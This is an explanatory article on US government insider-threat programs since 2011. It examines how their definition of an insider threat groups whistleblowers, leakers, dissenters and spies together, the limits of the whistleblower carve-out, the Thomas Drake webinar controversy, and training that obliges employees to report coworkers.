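# Whistleblowers Treated as Insider Threats in Security Programs

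## The US insider-threat program and the people it covers

An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's information, systems or premises. An insider threat is the danger that an insider will use that access, knowingly or not, to do harm. Since 2011 every US agency that handles classified information has had to run an insider-threat program, meaning the staff, rules and tools it uses to deter, detect and respond to threats from its own people. Companies run the same kind of program, usually called an insider-risk program. AI developers do so because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has the model.

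Whistleblowers are insiders who usually have to gather evidence of waste or illegality from systems that few people can see, then pass it to someone outside the normal chain of command. This can look a lot like the start of a leak to a security office. Critics say the US program groups whistleblowers, leakers and open dissenters with spies and killers. Defenders answer that its rules exempt lawful whistleblowing.

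### From WikiLeaks to a government-wide program

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst serving in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from networks she had access to through her job. She sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. The National Insider Threat Task Force, an interagency body, says it was created because of the WikiLeaks release.

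In October of the following year, President Barack Obama (2011) responded with *Executive Order 13587*, which directed every agency that operates or accesses classified computer networks to set up an insider-threat program. The order sought to give authorized users around the world immediate access to classified information while also keeping it safe, two aims that are in tension. An agency that shares information widely cannot rely on keeping people out, so it has to rely heavily on monitoring the people it has let in.

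The order also created the task force, co-chaired by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The FBI and a branch of the intelligence director's office lead it day to day, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *How We Work*. The task force had a year to write minimum standards binding on the whole executive branch. It also had to help agencies meet them and independently assess whether they did. The order bars all of these activities from targeting lawful, protected whistleblowing.

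Obama issued the standards on November 21, about six weeks late. His *Memorandum on the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) listed the dangers they should address: espionage, violence against the government or the nation, and the unauthorized disclosure of classified information. An unauthorized disclosure, or leak, means giving information to someone not permitted to have it, whatever the motive. The White House did not release the details at the time, as Federal News Network reported in *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats*. The policy and standards are now public in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), a compilation that takes its date from the order at its beginning.

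### What every agency must do

The 2012 policy gave agencies 180 days to establish a program with four functions.

Agencies must monitor their networks, and the standards require each one to be able to track what users do on every classified network it uses, with software that reacts to unusual behavior. Every employee with a security clearance (official permission to see classified information) also signs an agreement consenting to broader monitoring, which covers portable devices and any agency network, classified or not. The employee accepts that the results could be used against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings.

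Personnel security reviews use records the government already holds about its staff. Investigators may look at background checks, clearance decisions, reports of foreign travel and foreign contacts, financial disclosures and polygraph results. The standards also let investigators see files such as building-access records, print logs, payroll, requests to take outside work and disciplinary records. Individually, these are ordinary office records, but the program lets one team read them together.

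Employees must take awareness training within 30 days of starting work or receiving access to classified information, and every year after that. The training covers how foreign services recruit insiders, which behaviors count as indicators (warning signs of an insider threat) and how to report a colleague who shows them. Each agency must run an internal website with a secure way to submit these reports.

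All of this goes to a central team for analysis and response, often called a hub. The National Insider Threat Task Force explains that a single indicator may mean little, but several together may form a worrying pattern. If the team's preliminary review suggests a possible threat, it refers the matter to counterintelligence, security, law enforcement or the agency's inspector general. It must document each case and its response. The task force also stresses that a flagged employee may have no bad intent and may simply need help or further training, and it says early intervention can save a career.

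Employees take evidence of wrongdoing to their agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) also lists the inspector general's office among the "stakeholders" that should help build the agency's insider-threat program, because it holds information about employees' conduct. The guide recommends including whistleblower-protection officials in the planning group too, and the 2012 standards require agencies to have special procedures before insider-threat staff can ask for an inspector general's files. An inspector general who helps plan the program can also object if it starts to focus on complainants. But an employee with a complaint still has to bring it to an office that plays a part in the program.

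The four functions and the management rules around them break down into 26 minimum standards. By 2024, the task force had worked with more than 97 departments and agencies on meeting them.

### Who the program covers

The policy's definition of "employee" covers nearly everyone who works for the executive branch, except the President and Vice President. It includes civil servants, members of the armed forces, consultants, contractors, subcontractors, licensees and grantees. The minimum standards focus on those with access to classified information, though some agencies have extended their programs to sensitive unclassified information, according to the 2024 guide.

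Contractors came under the policy in two stages. From the start, it applied to contractor staff who used government classified networks. On May 18, 2016, the Defense Department changed its industrial security manual to require every contractor with a facility clearance to have its own insider-threat program by November 30. A facility clearance is the government's permission for a company to handle classified material. A cleared engineer at a defense firm may therefore fall under both the employer's program and the customer agency's. The 2024 guide leaves agencies, firms and the government's industrial-security authorities to work out how the two programs relate.

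Watchdog groups objected to the extension. The Project On Government Oversight's *DoD Expands Troubling Insider Threat Program to Contractors* accepted that classified information needs protection, but argued that the whistleblower provisions in these programs are hard to enforce and that oversight is weak even inside the government. By this reasoning, giving private employers the same tools multiplies a problem that agencies have not solved. The article predates the deadline, so its warning is a forecast, and it cites no cases of contractors misusing the programs.

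### The task force in 2026

The task force's parent, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) quoted former officials who expected severe cuts. One of them said a reorganization had already reduced the center's leadership from six senior and assistant directors to a single acting director. Closing the center outright would take an act of Congress. The committee-approved version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* proposed a new National Counterintelligence Center.

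The National Counterintelligence and Security Center still existed in July 2026, when it listed George "Wes" Street as its director and described insider risk across the executive branch as part of its job. On July 28, the acting intelligence chief, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% reduction in ODNI's staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). It is unclear how much of that reduction fell on insider-threat work.

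The task force has become less visible. Its home page, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) Mission*, is now on ODNI's archive site, though it lists training for 2026. ODNI's *Training* page lists a 2026 course for hub staff without mentioning the task force, but the course flyer, the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Hub Ops Course Flyer CY2026*, names the task force. The task force formally continues until the President decides that its work is done, and none of the changes at ODNI amounts to such a decision.

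Agency programs do not depend on the task force, because the 2011 order makes the head of each agency responsible for them. But a weakened task force might do less independent assessment, leaving agencies mostly with their own reports on how well they comply, including how well they protect whistleblowers.

### Spies, leakers, whistleblowers, dissenters and careless employees

Five kinds of people can come to an insider-threat program's attention, and ordinary language keeps them apart fairly well.

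A spy secretly serves a foreign power. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. A leaker gives information to people not permitted to have it, for any reason. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group. He did not claim to be exposing misconduct, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

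A whistleblower discloses what they reasonably believe is wrongdoing or serious danger, whether or not the law protects the disclosure. For example, Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), reported concerns about a wasteful and intrusive surveillance program to his superiors, inspectors general and congressional staff. A dissenter openly disagrees with their organization's policy or conduct and need not disclose anything. In 2025, for example, employees of the Environmental Protection Agency signed a public letter against their leadership's policies, and the agency put about 140 of them on leave.

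Careless employees do harm without meaning to. John Deutch, a director of the CIA in the 1990s, kept classified files on home computers that he also used to go online. The task force's fact sheet also includes people whom an adversary has deceived into helping.

Some cases fit more than one of these categories. Drake later spoke to a newspaper reporter, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, a 1917 law that the government uses against both spies and leakers. The case collapsed in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over his use of an NSA computer. Manning released a video of a US helicopter crew killing civilians in Baghdad, which many people regard as evidence of wrongdoing, and a large number of cables that exposed no wrongdoing. She was a leaker by any definition, and she has a fair claim to be a whistleblower for part of what she released. A court-martial sentenced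 her to 35 years, and Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

### The lawful channels

US law protects only some whistleblowing. A protected disclosure is one that the law shields from retaliation because of its content and recipient. Three legal instruments provide most of the protection for federal employees.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, serious mismanagement, major waste of public money, misuse of official power, or a significant and specific threat to the public's health or safety. Employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates such cases. The act does not cover employees of the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies, and the FBI has a separate system.

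Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 mainly gives intelligence staff and contractors a way to get classified complaints to Congress. The employee reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass the complaint on, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first give notice and get instructions on how to do so securely.

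That last step can hold up a complaint until the instructions arrive, however long that takes. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 306 of the pending bill would require inspectors general to provide security guidance within seven days of learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees. The 1998 act also excludes differences of opinion about public policy from its definition of an urgent concern, so it doesn't help someone who dissents from a policy.

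The act did not forbid retaliation. Obama partly addressed this with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which he signed in October 2012, six weeks before he issued the insider-threat standards. The directive prohibits reprisals against intelligence employees who use approved channels, and it bars agencies from using security clearances to punish protected disclosures. Congress wrote similar protections into statute in 2014.

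The rules for classified and unclassified information differ most when an employee goes to a reporter. The 1989 act does not restrict whom an employee may tell, so a disclosure to a newspaper can qualify. But it makes an exception for information that a statute specifically bars from release or that an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defense or foreign affairs. Classified information falls under that exception. The act still protects employees who take it to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, but those who take it to a reporter lose that protection and risk prosecution under the Espionage Act, which has no public-interest defense.

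Robert MacLean's case shows that whistleblower protection can depend on the legal status of the information disclosed. In 2003, during a hijacking alert, MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights to save money. The Transportation Security Administration fired him for disclosing "sensitive security information", an unclassified category protected by the agency's own regulations. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two. It held that an agency regulation is not a "law" that can exclude a disclosure from protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

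An NSA analyst with the same kind of unclassified evidence would have less protection. Presidential Policy Directive 19 protects disclosures to listed recipients such as supervisors, inspectors general and, through the 1998 route, the intelligence committees. The main statutes for employees of government contractors also list the recipients they cover, and none of these lists includes the press.

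## How the official definition groups leakers, dissenters and spies

The official definition of an insider threat depends mainly on whether a person's access could lead to harm, while a whistleblower's legal protection depends on who employs them, what they disclose and who receives it. The definition therefore puts people whom the law treats very differently into one category, which critics call conflation. A separate clause, or carve-out, exempts lawful whistleblowing from the program.

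### The 2012 definition

The 2012 policy, which the National Insider Threat Task Force drafted, defines an insider broadly as any person with authorized access to any US government resource, including buildings, equipment and other personnel. An insider threat is the threat that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States". The policy lists four examples of the damage: espionage, terrorism, the "unauthorized disclosure of national security information", and the loss or weakening of an agency's "resources or capabilities".

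The official definition applies regardless of intent. A spy who sells a document, an official who leaves it on a train and an employee who gives it to a reporter to expose a crime may all fit it. The words "wittingly or unwittingly" are useful because they let an agency step in when a foreign service is deceiving an employee, without first accusing the employee of disloyalty. But they also mean that acting in good faith does not exclude a person from the definition.

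The policy leaves "harm" undefined. The drafters tied it to national security, which on a plain reading excludes mere embarrassment, but they set no threshold of seriousness and did not say who decides whether harm has occurred. In practice, the agency running the program makes the first judgment, and it may be the agency whose conduct a whistleblower has exposed. The definition also does not require anyone to weigh the harm of a disclosure against its public benefit.

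The listed examples differ in kind. Espionage and terrorism are acts with a hostile purpose, while an unauthorized disclosure may have any purpose, and a loss of resources is a result that could have many causes. Listing them together does not make them equally grave, but problems arise if the same staff respond to all of them in the same way.

The definition also leaves unclear which information counts. Obama's cover memorandum named the unauthorized disclosure of classified information as a threat, but the definition uses the looser phrase "national security information", which the policy does not define separately. The phrase more plausibly means only classified information, because the policy's stated aim is to protect such information. But the last item on the list, about resources and capabilities, need not involve secret information, and a manager could argue that almost any damaging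 disclosure degrades an agency's capabilities.

The list does not include open dissent. An employee who criticizes a policy in a meeting has disclosed nothing, and it would be hard to show that they harmed national security. The risk to dissenters comes from how agencies apply the definition, particularly if they treat discontent as a warning sign.

### Spy-hunters and suspected leakers

The public could not read the definition until June 2013. McClatchy reporters Jonathan Landay and Marisa Taylor obtained the policy, and the government's counterintelligence office then released it. Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out a practical consequence in *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*.

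The policy requires agencies to use their counterintelligence resources against insider threats, train program staff in counterintelligence, and give those staff access to "all relevant databases and files". Aftergood argued that because the category includes leakers, the government can now use its counterintelligence and counterterrorism specialists against people it suspects of leaking. As a remedy, he preferred that the government keep reexamining what it classifies, which would leave fewer secrets to protect and give employees more reason to respect those that remained.

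Later guidance supports his reading of the policy. In its 2024 guide, the National Insider Threat Task Force describes programs that look at "seemingly innocuous events" from a counterintelligence and security perspective. This makes sense for catching spies, who try to appear ordinary. But an employee who quietly meets a reporter or an inspector general may also avoid attention for fear of retaliation.

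One legal distinction between spies and leakers remains inside the program. Section 811 of a 1994 intelligence law requires agencies to tell the FBI immediately when classified information may have gone to a foreign power or its agent. The FBI can then use tools that most agencies lack, such as foreign-intelligence warrants and surveillance teams. A leak to a newspaper does not by itself trigger this duty. But when a hub finds that someone has copied files, its staff may not yet know who was meant to receive them.

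Aftergood's argument is about what the policy allows, not how often agencies have used counterintelligence methods against leakers. The government had already grouped spies and leakers together before 2011. The Espionage Act covers both, and prosecutors indicted Drake under it 18 months before Obama signed the order. The 2012 policy extended the grouping from criminal cases to routine monitoring and training, which affect many more people.

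Some internal language was stronger than the definition. McClatchy obtained a Defense Department strategy for the program dated June 1, 2012, almost six months before Obama issued the policy. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the strategy told readers to "hammer this fact home": "leaking is tantamount to aiding the enemies of the United States".

Aiding the enemy is also a crime under military law and can carry the death penalty. To convict someone of giving intelligence to the enemy, a court must find that they did so knowingly. Manning faced this charge, and in July 2013 a military judge acquitted her of it but convicted her of other offenses, including violations of the Espionage Act. The Defense Department's strategy therefore equated leaking with aiding the enemy, although a military court distinguished between them in the case that had led to the insider-threat program.

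McClatchy also found that some agencies were using what it called "catchall definitions" to pursue unauthorized disclosures of any information, including unclassified material. Federal employees can often lawfully disclose unclassified evidence of wrongdoing, so an agency that pursues every unauthorized disclosure will catch protected whistleblowers along with leakers.

### Thomas Drake on a slide of killers and spies

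On November 17, 2015, Patricia Larsen, an ODNI official, gave a webinar for the defense industry on behalf of the task force. One of her slides showed examples of insider threats, according to The Daily Beast's *Government Compares NSA Whistleblower to Ft. Hood Shooter, Soviet Spies* (2015). The slide included Drake, the NSA whistleblower, alongside Nidal Hasan, who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, and Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow.

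Larsen did distinguish Drake and Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who gave journalists documents about mass surveillance, from people whom a foreign government had recruited. She called the two men "self-radicalized". When the moderator asked whether Snowden was different from Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, she said he definitely was. But "self-radicalized" usually describes terrorists, and Larsen said all ten of the insiders she discussed had a strong egotistical streak. The presentation also listed SecureDrop, which news organizations use to receive documents from anonymous sources, as part of the threat.

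In her most sweeping remark, as The Daily Beast paraphrased it, she emphasized that employees who damage the reputation of a government body or business by exposing inside information should count as insider threats. Only the end of the sentence, "would be in the business world", is a direct quotation in the article, though critics later quoted the whole paraphrase.

If the paraphrase is accurate, Larsen went well beyond the policy, which covers harm to U.S. security and does not mention reputation. The difference matters to whistleblowers because a true report of waste or crime nearly always damages an agency's reputation.

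The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, used its blog, Unredacted, to point out another problem with the presentation. The slide immediately before Drake's listed "Exonerated innocent individuals" among the successes of insider-threat programs. The Archive also wrongly described Drake himself as exonerated, and The Daily Beast's subheading wrongly claimed that he "was cleared of wrongdoing".

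A grand jury indicted Drake in April 2010 on charges of mishandling classified information, obstructing justice and making false statements. Prosecutors abandoned all ten felony counts (Aftergood, *Drake to Ask for Probation at Sentencing Hearing*, 2011). They had suspected him of leaking classified information to the press, which he denied, but they never charged him with it (Aftergood, *Settlement Reached in Thomas Drake "Leak" Case*, 2011).

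The prosecution of Thomas Drake, who had faced up to 35 years in prison, collapsed after a judge ruled that he could not defend himself unless the government revealed details of the NSA's telecommunications work. Rather than reveal them, the government withdrew the evidence behind several central charges, according to The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses*.

Thomas Drake pleaded guilty on June 10, 2011, to one misdemeanor, intentionally exceeding his authorized access to a computer (Department of Justice, *Former NSA Senior Executive Pleads Guilty to Unauthorized Access of Government Computer*, 2011). In July, the court sentenced him to a year's probation, 240 hours of community service and a $25 penalty (Knight Institute, *Judgment re: Thomas Drake*, 2011). After the hearing, Drake said the leak investigation had "personally and professionally shattered"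 him and four colleagues (CBS News, *No Jail Time, Fine For Ex-NSA Official In Leaking Case*).

Drake was therefore convicted of misusing a computer, not of leaking. A trainer could fairly use his case to explain rules about computer access. But anyone who saw his name beside those of two mass murderers and a spy could reasonably conclude that a court had found him guilty of a comparable crime.

The webinar is significant because Larsen was representing the body that drafted the definition and teaches other agencies how to apply it. But one webinar is not enough to establish how hubs across the government treat whistleblowers.

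### The argument that harm does not depend on motive

Larsen also gave the main defense of the grouping. She argued that it does not matter to a government agency whether sincere ideals or psychosis drives an employee, because the threat to sensitive information is the same. Alexis truly believed that someone was attacking him with low-frequency waves, but that did not lessen the harm to the people he shot.

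The National Insider Threat Task Force points out in its fact sheet that once the press publishes classified information, every adversary can read it. A spy usually supplies one government, which has reasons to keep the information to itself. A well-meaning leaker may therefore do more damage than a spy, for example by revealing a surveillance method to all of its targets at once.

An essay from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, described leaks as hampering US efforts against terrorism and nuclear proliferation. Its author also acknowledged that the government's crackdown on leakers had alarmed many defenders of press freedom, and presented the two concerns as in direct conflict.

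The argument is also practical, because monitoring software can record that an analyst copied 10,000 files but not why. If an agency waits to establish the motive before acting, the files may already be gone.

This is a good argument for including leaks of classified files in a prevention program, but a weaker defense of the whole category. Unclassified evidence of waste contains no secret that an adversary could exploit in this way, and damaging an agency's reputation is a different kind of harm from compromising an intelligence source.

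Critics can object to the 2012 insider-threat definition without arguing that it should consider motive. US whistleblower law does not depend on good motives either. Six days after issuing the insider-threat standards, Obama signed the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act, under which an employee's motive cannot disqualify a disclosure from protection. An employee who reports a real fraud out of spite is still protected, because protection depends on what the person disclosed and to whom. The drafters of the 2012 definition could have used the same test to separate a report to an inspector general from a sale to a foreign intelligence service without considering motive.

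### The carve-out and its limits

Obama's 2011 order distinguishes protected whistleblowing from other disclosures. Under section 7(e), the bodies it created and the activities it directs "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures by government employees and contractors that are "lawful under and protected by" the whistleblower acts of 1989 and 1998, the Inspector General Act of 1978, or similar statutes, regulations or policies.

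The carve-out bars insider-threat programs from applying any of their three tasks to protected disclosures: deterring, detecting and mitigating. Its reference to similar policies also covers later protections, such as the directive on intelligence whistleblowers that Obama signed the following year.

One of section 7(e)'s four limits is that it only forbids programs to "seek" out protected disclosures, which seems to concern the programs' purpose. If investigators looking for a leak come across an employee's complaint to an inspector general, they can say they were not seeking it, so it matters how monitoring software handles such complaints.

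The carve-out also protects disclosures but does not mention the steps that lead up to them. An employee may have to search for, print or copy records before making a complaint. A program can treat this activity as suspicious even if the complaint itself will be lawful.

Section 7(e) also adds no protection of its own, because its carve-out covers only disclosures that other laws and policies protect. Those rules don't protect an NSA analyst who takes unclassified evidence of waste to a reporter, so the carve-out doesn't cover that disclosure.

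Finally, the carve-out applies only to activities under the 2011 order, and agencies have other powers to investigate their staff. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Guide to Accompany the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2013) refers them to a 1953 order that lets them look into any information suggesting that keeping an employee may not be consistent with national security. An agency could argue that section 7(e) does not cover an inquiry under the 1953 order.

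The 2012 policy and standards do little to fill these gaps. They mention whistleblowers twice, once about protecting employees from retaliation and once in a requirement to follow whistleblower protections. Neither passage changes the definition, so an official who reads only the definition will find no exemption for whistleblowers.

An employee also cannot sue to enforce the carve-out in section 7(e), even with proof that a program targeted a protected complaint. Under section 7(i), the order creates no right or benefit that a person could enforce against the government. Presidents routinely include this language in executive orders, so it is not evidence of hostility to whistleblowers.

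Whistleblowers can still use the remedies in the underlying statutes, but they generally must show that the agency took some action against them, such as demoting them or revoking their clearance. A hub reading an employee's messages or opening a file on them may not be enough. The remaining safeguards are internal. Each agency head must have officials review whether the program follows its own policy and the law, and the task force conducts separate assessments.

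### Six employees and two texts

Six cases show how the definition and the carve-out work together. In the fourth row, an employee gives evidence of waste to a reporter.

| Employee | Does the definition cover them? | Does section 7(e) exempt them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid spy | Yes, as espionage | No | An insider threat on any view |
| Leaker of classified files to the press | Yes, as unauthorized disclosure | No, because whistleblower law does not protect such leaks | An insider threat, even if the files reveal a crime |
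| Complainant to an inspector general | No, because the recipient may lawfully receive the complaint | Yes, for the complaint itself | Exempt, but gathering evidence may still raise an alert |
| Source of unclassified evidence of waste | Probably not, unless the agency reads "resources or capabilities" broadly | Usually yes for civilian staff whom the 1989 act covers; no for NSA or CIA staff who go to the press | Depends on the employer and on whether a statute bars release |
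| Open internal critic | No | No, because there is no disclosure to exempt | Outside the definition, but with no express protection |
| Careless employee | Yes, if the carelessness harms security | No | An insider threat, though training may be the right response |

The spy and the careless employee are easy to classify, though it may seem harsh to call both insider threats. An employee who complains through official channels is also fairly well protected on paper. The leaker is a harder case because the contents of the files make no difference. Manning's video of the helicopter attack and the diplomatic cables that exposed no wrongdoing both count as unauthorized disclosures, and neither qualifies for the exception for whistleblowers.

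People who disclose unclassified evidence are the most at risk if the definition is read loosely. MacLean, the air marshal who told a reporter about planned cuts to flight security, won at the Supreme Court because no statute barred his disclosure. An insider-threat official who knew only that he had given internal security information to the press would probably have called it a leak, as his own agency did. The legal question took more than a decade to settle.

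Section 7(e) covers only disclosures, so it does not protect an employee who openly disagrees with a policy. The task force warns agencies against collecting information that relates solely to constitutionally protected activities, such as speech. However, the 2013 and 2024 guides both list this warning among additional safeguards for more intrusive monitoring, not among the minimum standards. The warning also does not stop an agency from collecting information about an employee's criticism if the agency can connect that criticism to a security concern.

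### Official efforts to separate whistleblowers from threats

In November 2013, two years before Larsen showed the Drake slide, the National Insider Threat Task Force's staff wrote in its guide, "Whistleblowers are not insider threats and are protected under federal statutes". The sentence appears in an appendix of suggested answers to press questions, directly after a restatement of the 2012 definition. The guide was for official use, and ODNI released it only in July 2017, after a Freedom of Information Act request.

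In the same appendix, the suggested answer to a question about civil rights is that employees who do nothing wrong "have little to worry about". This is poor reassurance for a whistleblower, who may have done nothing wrong and still have good reason to fear an investigation.

The slide led 22 organizations to complain to Charles McCullough, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. Groups from across the political spectrum, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-market R Street Institute, signed the letter of January 6, 2016, which POGO published as *22 Organizations Ask the IC IG to Investigate Insider Threat Program* (2016). They asked McCullough to investigate whether anyone had improperly used the program to target or identify whistleblowers, and to lead a revision of its manuals, guidance and training so that they properly explained what counts as a protected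 disclosure.

The organizations argued that section 7(e) has no enforcement mechanism. That is true of the courts, but they overlooked the internal reviews, which may be weak. The organizations also accused ODNI of equating disclosures of unclassified information with espionage and sabotage, citing the task force's fact sheet. Their accusation goes further than the web-archived version, which lists "national security information" and does not mention unclassified material. The letter's strongest point concerns the slide, which directly contradicted the task force's written position. The organizations did not name any employee whom a program had pursued for a protected disclosure, and their request was partly meant to find out whether this had happened.

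In December 2016 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, published a whistleblower training curriculum. The Intercept reported that the four-part course was for all federal employees and contractors with access to classified information and taught them how to report illegality, waste, fraud and abuse without exposing secrets. It provided some of the training that the 22 organizations had wanted. But Clapper had promised it in the fall of 2015, before they wrote their letter, so the letter cannot have prompted his promise.

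Critics thought better training would have limited effect. Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer for Drake and Snowden, told The Intercept that the guidance was "not bad", but that agencies tend to like whistleblowers only in theory. Drake said training was not the problem, because employees who speak up can still lose their clearances and jobs. Bradley Moss, who also represents intelligence whistleblowers, argued that the culture would change only if Congress gave whistleblowers a real right to judicial review. Michael German, a former FBI agent at the Brennan Center for Justice, welcomed the course but also wanted stronger laws and leadership.

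Their objections apply to any effort that relies on wording alone. Still, a course can help an employee find a lawful channel, which matters because an employee who goes to the wrong recipient by mistake may lose all legal protection.

The National Insider Threat Task Force included a correction in its 2017 guide, a box that separates "lawful whistleblowing" from "the unlawful act of leaking". It describes a lawful disclosure as one made to a recipient legally allowed to receive it. The task force tells agencies to explain the difference to supervisors and employees. It also suggests consulting inspectors general and whistleblower officials, and warns that programs could inadvertently enable retaliation.

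These improve on the 2013 guide by bringing whistleblower protection into the instructions for responding to a suspected threat, where it is more likely to influence decisions than in advice about the media. According to the guide, an agency meets the minimum standard only if its written response procedures ensure that whistleblower protections are enforced.

But the contrast between lawful whistleblowing and unlawful leaking is too simple. It works well for classified information, where whether a disclosure is lawful usually depends on who receives it. With unclassified information, a disclosure to a reporter can be lawful whistleblowing, as it was in MacLean's case. An employee or supervisor who reads the box without knowing this could easily assume that any contact with the press is leaking. The box also does not mention dissenters.

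The National Insider Threat Task Force repeated the box word for word in its 2024 guide. The guide still uses the 2012 definition and has no equivalent of the explicit statement that whistleblowers are not insider threats. It also lists equal-opportunity complaints among the personnel records that programs may find useful, without explaining there how to avoid treating a complaint as a sign of danger.

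The National Insider Threat Task Force's *NITTF Policy & Legal* page describes the 2011 order and the 2012 policy as "foundational and dynamic documents" that the task force continually monitors. The definition has changed much less than the guidance around it. Agencies now have clearer instructions to protect employees who take complaints through approved channels, but the wording has hardly improved for open critics or people who give unclassified evidence to the press. The task force's clearest correction, its 2013 statement about whistleblowers, appeared in a set of answers for reporters. It would do more good in the definition, which binds every agency.

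## Training employees to report their coworkers

Federal employees learn what "insider threat" means in a training course, and few will ever read the 2012 definition. They then have a duty to report colleagues who seem to fit the term. A coworker who finds a whistleblower's behavior odd can therefore report them before any software raises an alert.

### From the course to an inquiry

The 2012 standards set the 30-day and yearly deadlines for the course. They also require agencies to cover threats in employees' personal lives as well as at work, and to verify that everyone has completed the training. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Maturity Framework* (2018), which sets optional goals beyond the minimum, calls for training all employees, with or without a clearance.

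Before the program existed, a 1995 executive order already "encouraged and expected" employees to report anything that raised doubts about a colleague's fitness to see classified information. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in June 2017, made reporting mandatory for clearance holders. They must report colleagues for specific problems such as unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse, criminal conduct and unwillingness to follow rules. They must also report any other activity that raises doubts about whether a colleague should keep their clearance, a category that leaves a great deal to the coworker's judgment.

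The employee can send a report through the agency's secure website or take it to a supervisor or security officer. The hub then checks the report against its records and decides whether to refer the case. The *Insider Threat Awareness Briefing* (2024), an official presentation for federal and contractor staff, lists seven fields that a program draws on: human resources, law enforcement, security, counterintelligence, legal, mental health and cybersecurity. A report about a colleague's mood may therefore reach a psychologist, a police officer or both. The briefing's list does not include inspectors general. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021) also require each agency to set rules for keeping records, so a report that leads to no action may stay on file.

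Under the 2017 directive, an employee who fails to report can lose their clearance. Service members risk more, because ignoring a reporting order can be a crime under military law. An honest but mistaken report normally carries no penalty, so anyone who takes the rules seriously has good reason to report a doubtful case.

### How agencies applied the duty in 2013

For *Obama's crackdown views leaks as aiding enemies of U.S.*, Taylor and Landay (2013) reviewed documents from across the government in the program's second year. They found that millions of employees and contractors had to watch coworkers for "high-risk persons or behaviors" and could face penalties, including criminal charges, for not reporting them. Under the Defense Department strategy that equated leaking with aiding the enemy, managers had to punish clear failures to report, including failures to self-report. Security managers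 had to reprimand workers, or revoke their clearances, for a single severe infraction or several lesser ones.

The program reached the Peace Corps, the Social Security Administration and the Education and Agriculture departments, because the 2011 order covers any agency that can access classified networks. The Education Department's training manual warned that "certain life experiences" might turn a trusted user into a threat. Its examples were stress, divorce, financial problems and "frustrations with co-workers or the organization". Most people who report wrongdoing at work are already frustrated with the organization.

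Employees of the Agriculture Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service, had an online tutorial called "Treason 101" on the psychological profile of spies. The Defense Security Service, which oversaw security at contractors, listed working outside normal hours as behavior to report. Reason (2013), a libertarian magazine, objected to the program's spread into agencies with little connection to national security.

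The Army's rule went furthest, requiring personnel to report unauthorized disclosures of unclassified information, including details about military facilities and activities. Some of those disclosures could be lawful whistleblowing.

There is less evidence about other agencies. The Peace Corps was still building its program, and an official there would say only that the agency took its duty to protect sensitive information very seriously. Taylor and Landay documented what agencies told their staff to do, but they did not count the reports that followed or identify anyone whom a coworker had reported for whistleblowing under the new program.

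One of their sources, a senior Pentagon official, predicted that managers would use the profiles of disgruntled employees against legitimate whistleblowers. He pointed out that whistleblower laws do not stop an agency from profiling someone before it retaliates.

### The Pentagon's awareness course

Other agencies and contractors can use the Defense Department's Insider Threat Awareness course to meet the annual requirement. Its theme is "if you see something, say something," and it teaches the indicators through case studies. The main argument for reporting comes from past cases, in which coworkers often admitted after an arrest that they had noticed something wrong but kept quiet because they either did not recognize the pattern or did not want to cause trouble for a colleague.

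Coworkers or employers noticed warning signs in several real cases. The Navy did not investigate Jonathan Pollard, one of its intelligence analysts who spied for Israel, when he failed polygraph tests and lied to his supervisors. It caught him only after a coworker saw him leave a top-secret facility with classified documents. Before Nidal Hasan's attack at Fort Hood, an instructor and a colleague had each called him a "ticking time bomb", yet he received praise in his official evaluations. Aaron Alexis's employer learned a month before the Navy Yard shooting that he believed people were following him. It withdrew his access for two days, then restored it without telling the government.

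These cases strongly support reporting someone who removes secret files, defends violence or seems to be losing touch with reality, but they are much weaker support for reporting a divorce or a bad mood. The course designers also chose cases that ended badly, so the cases cannot show how many harmless employees behaved similarly.

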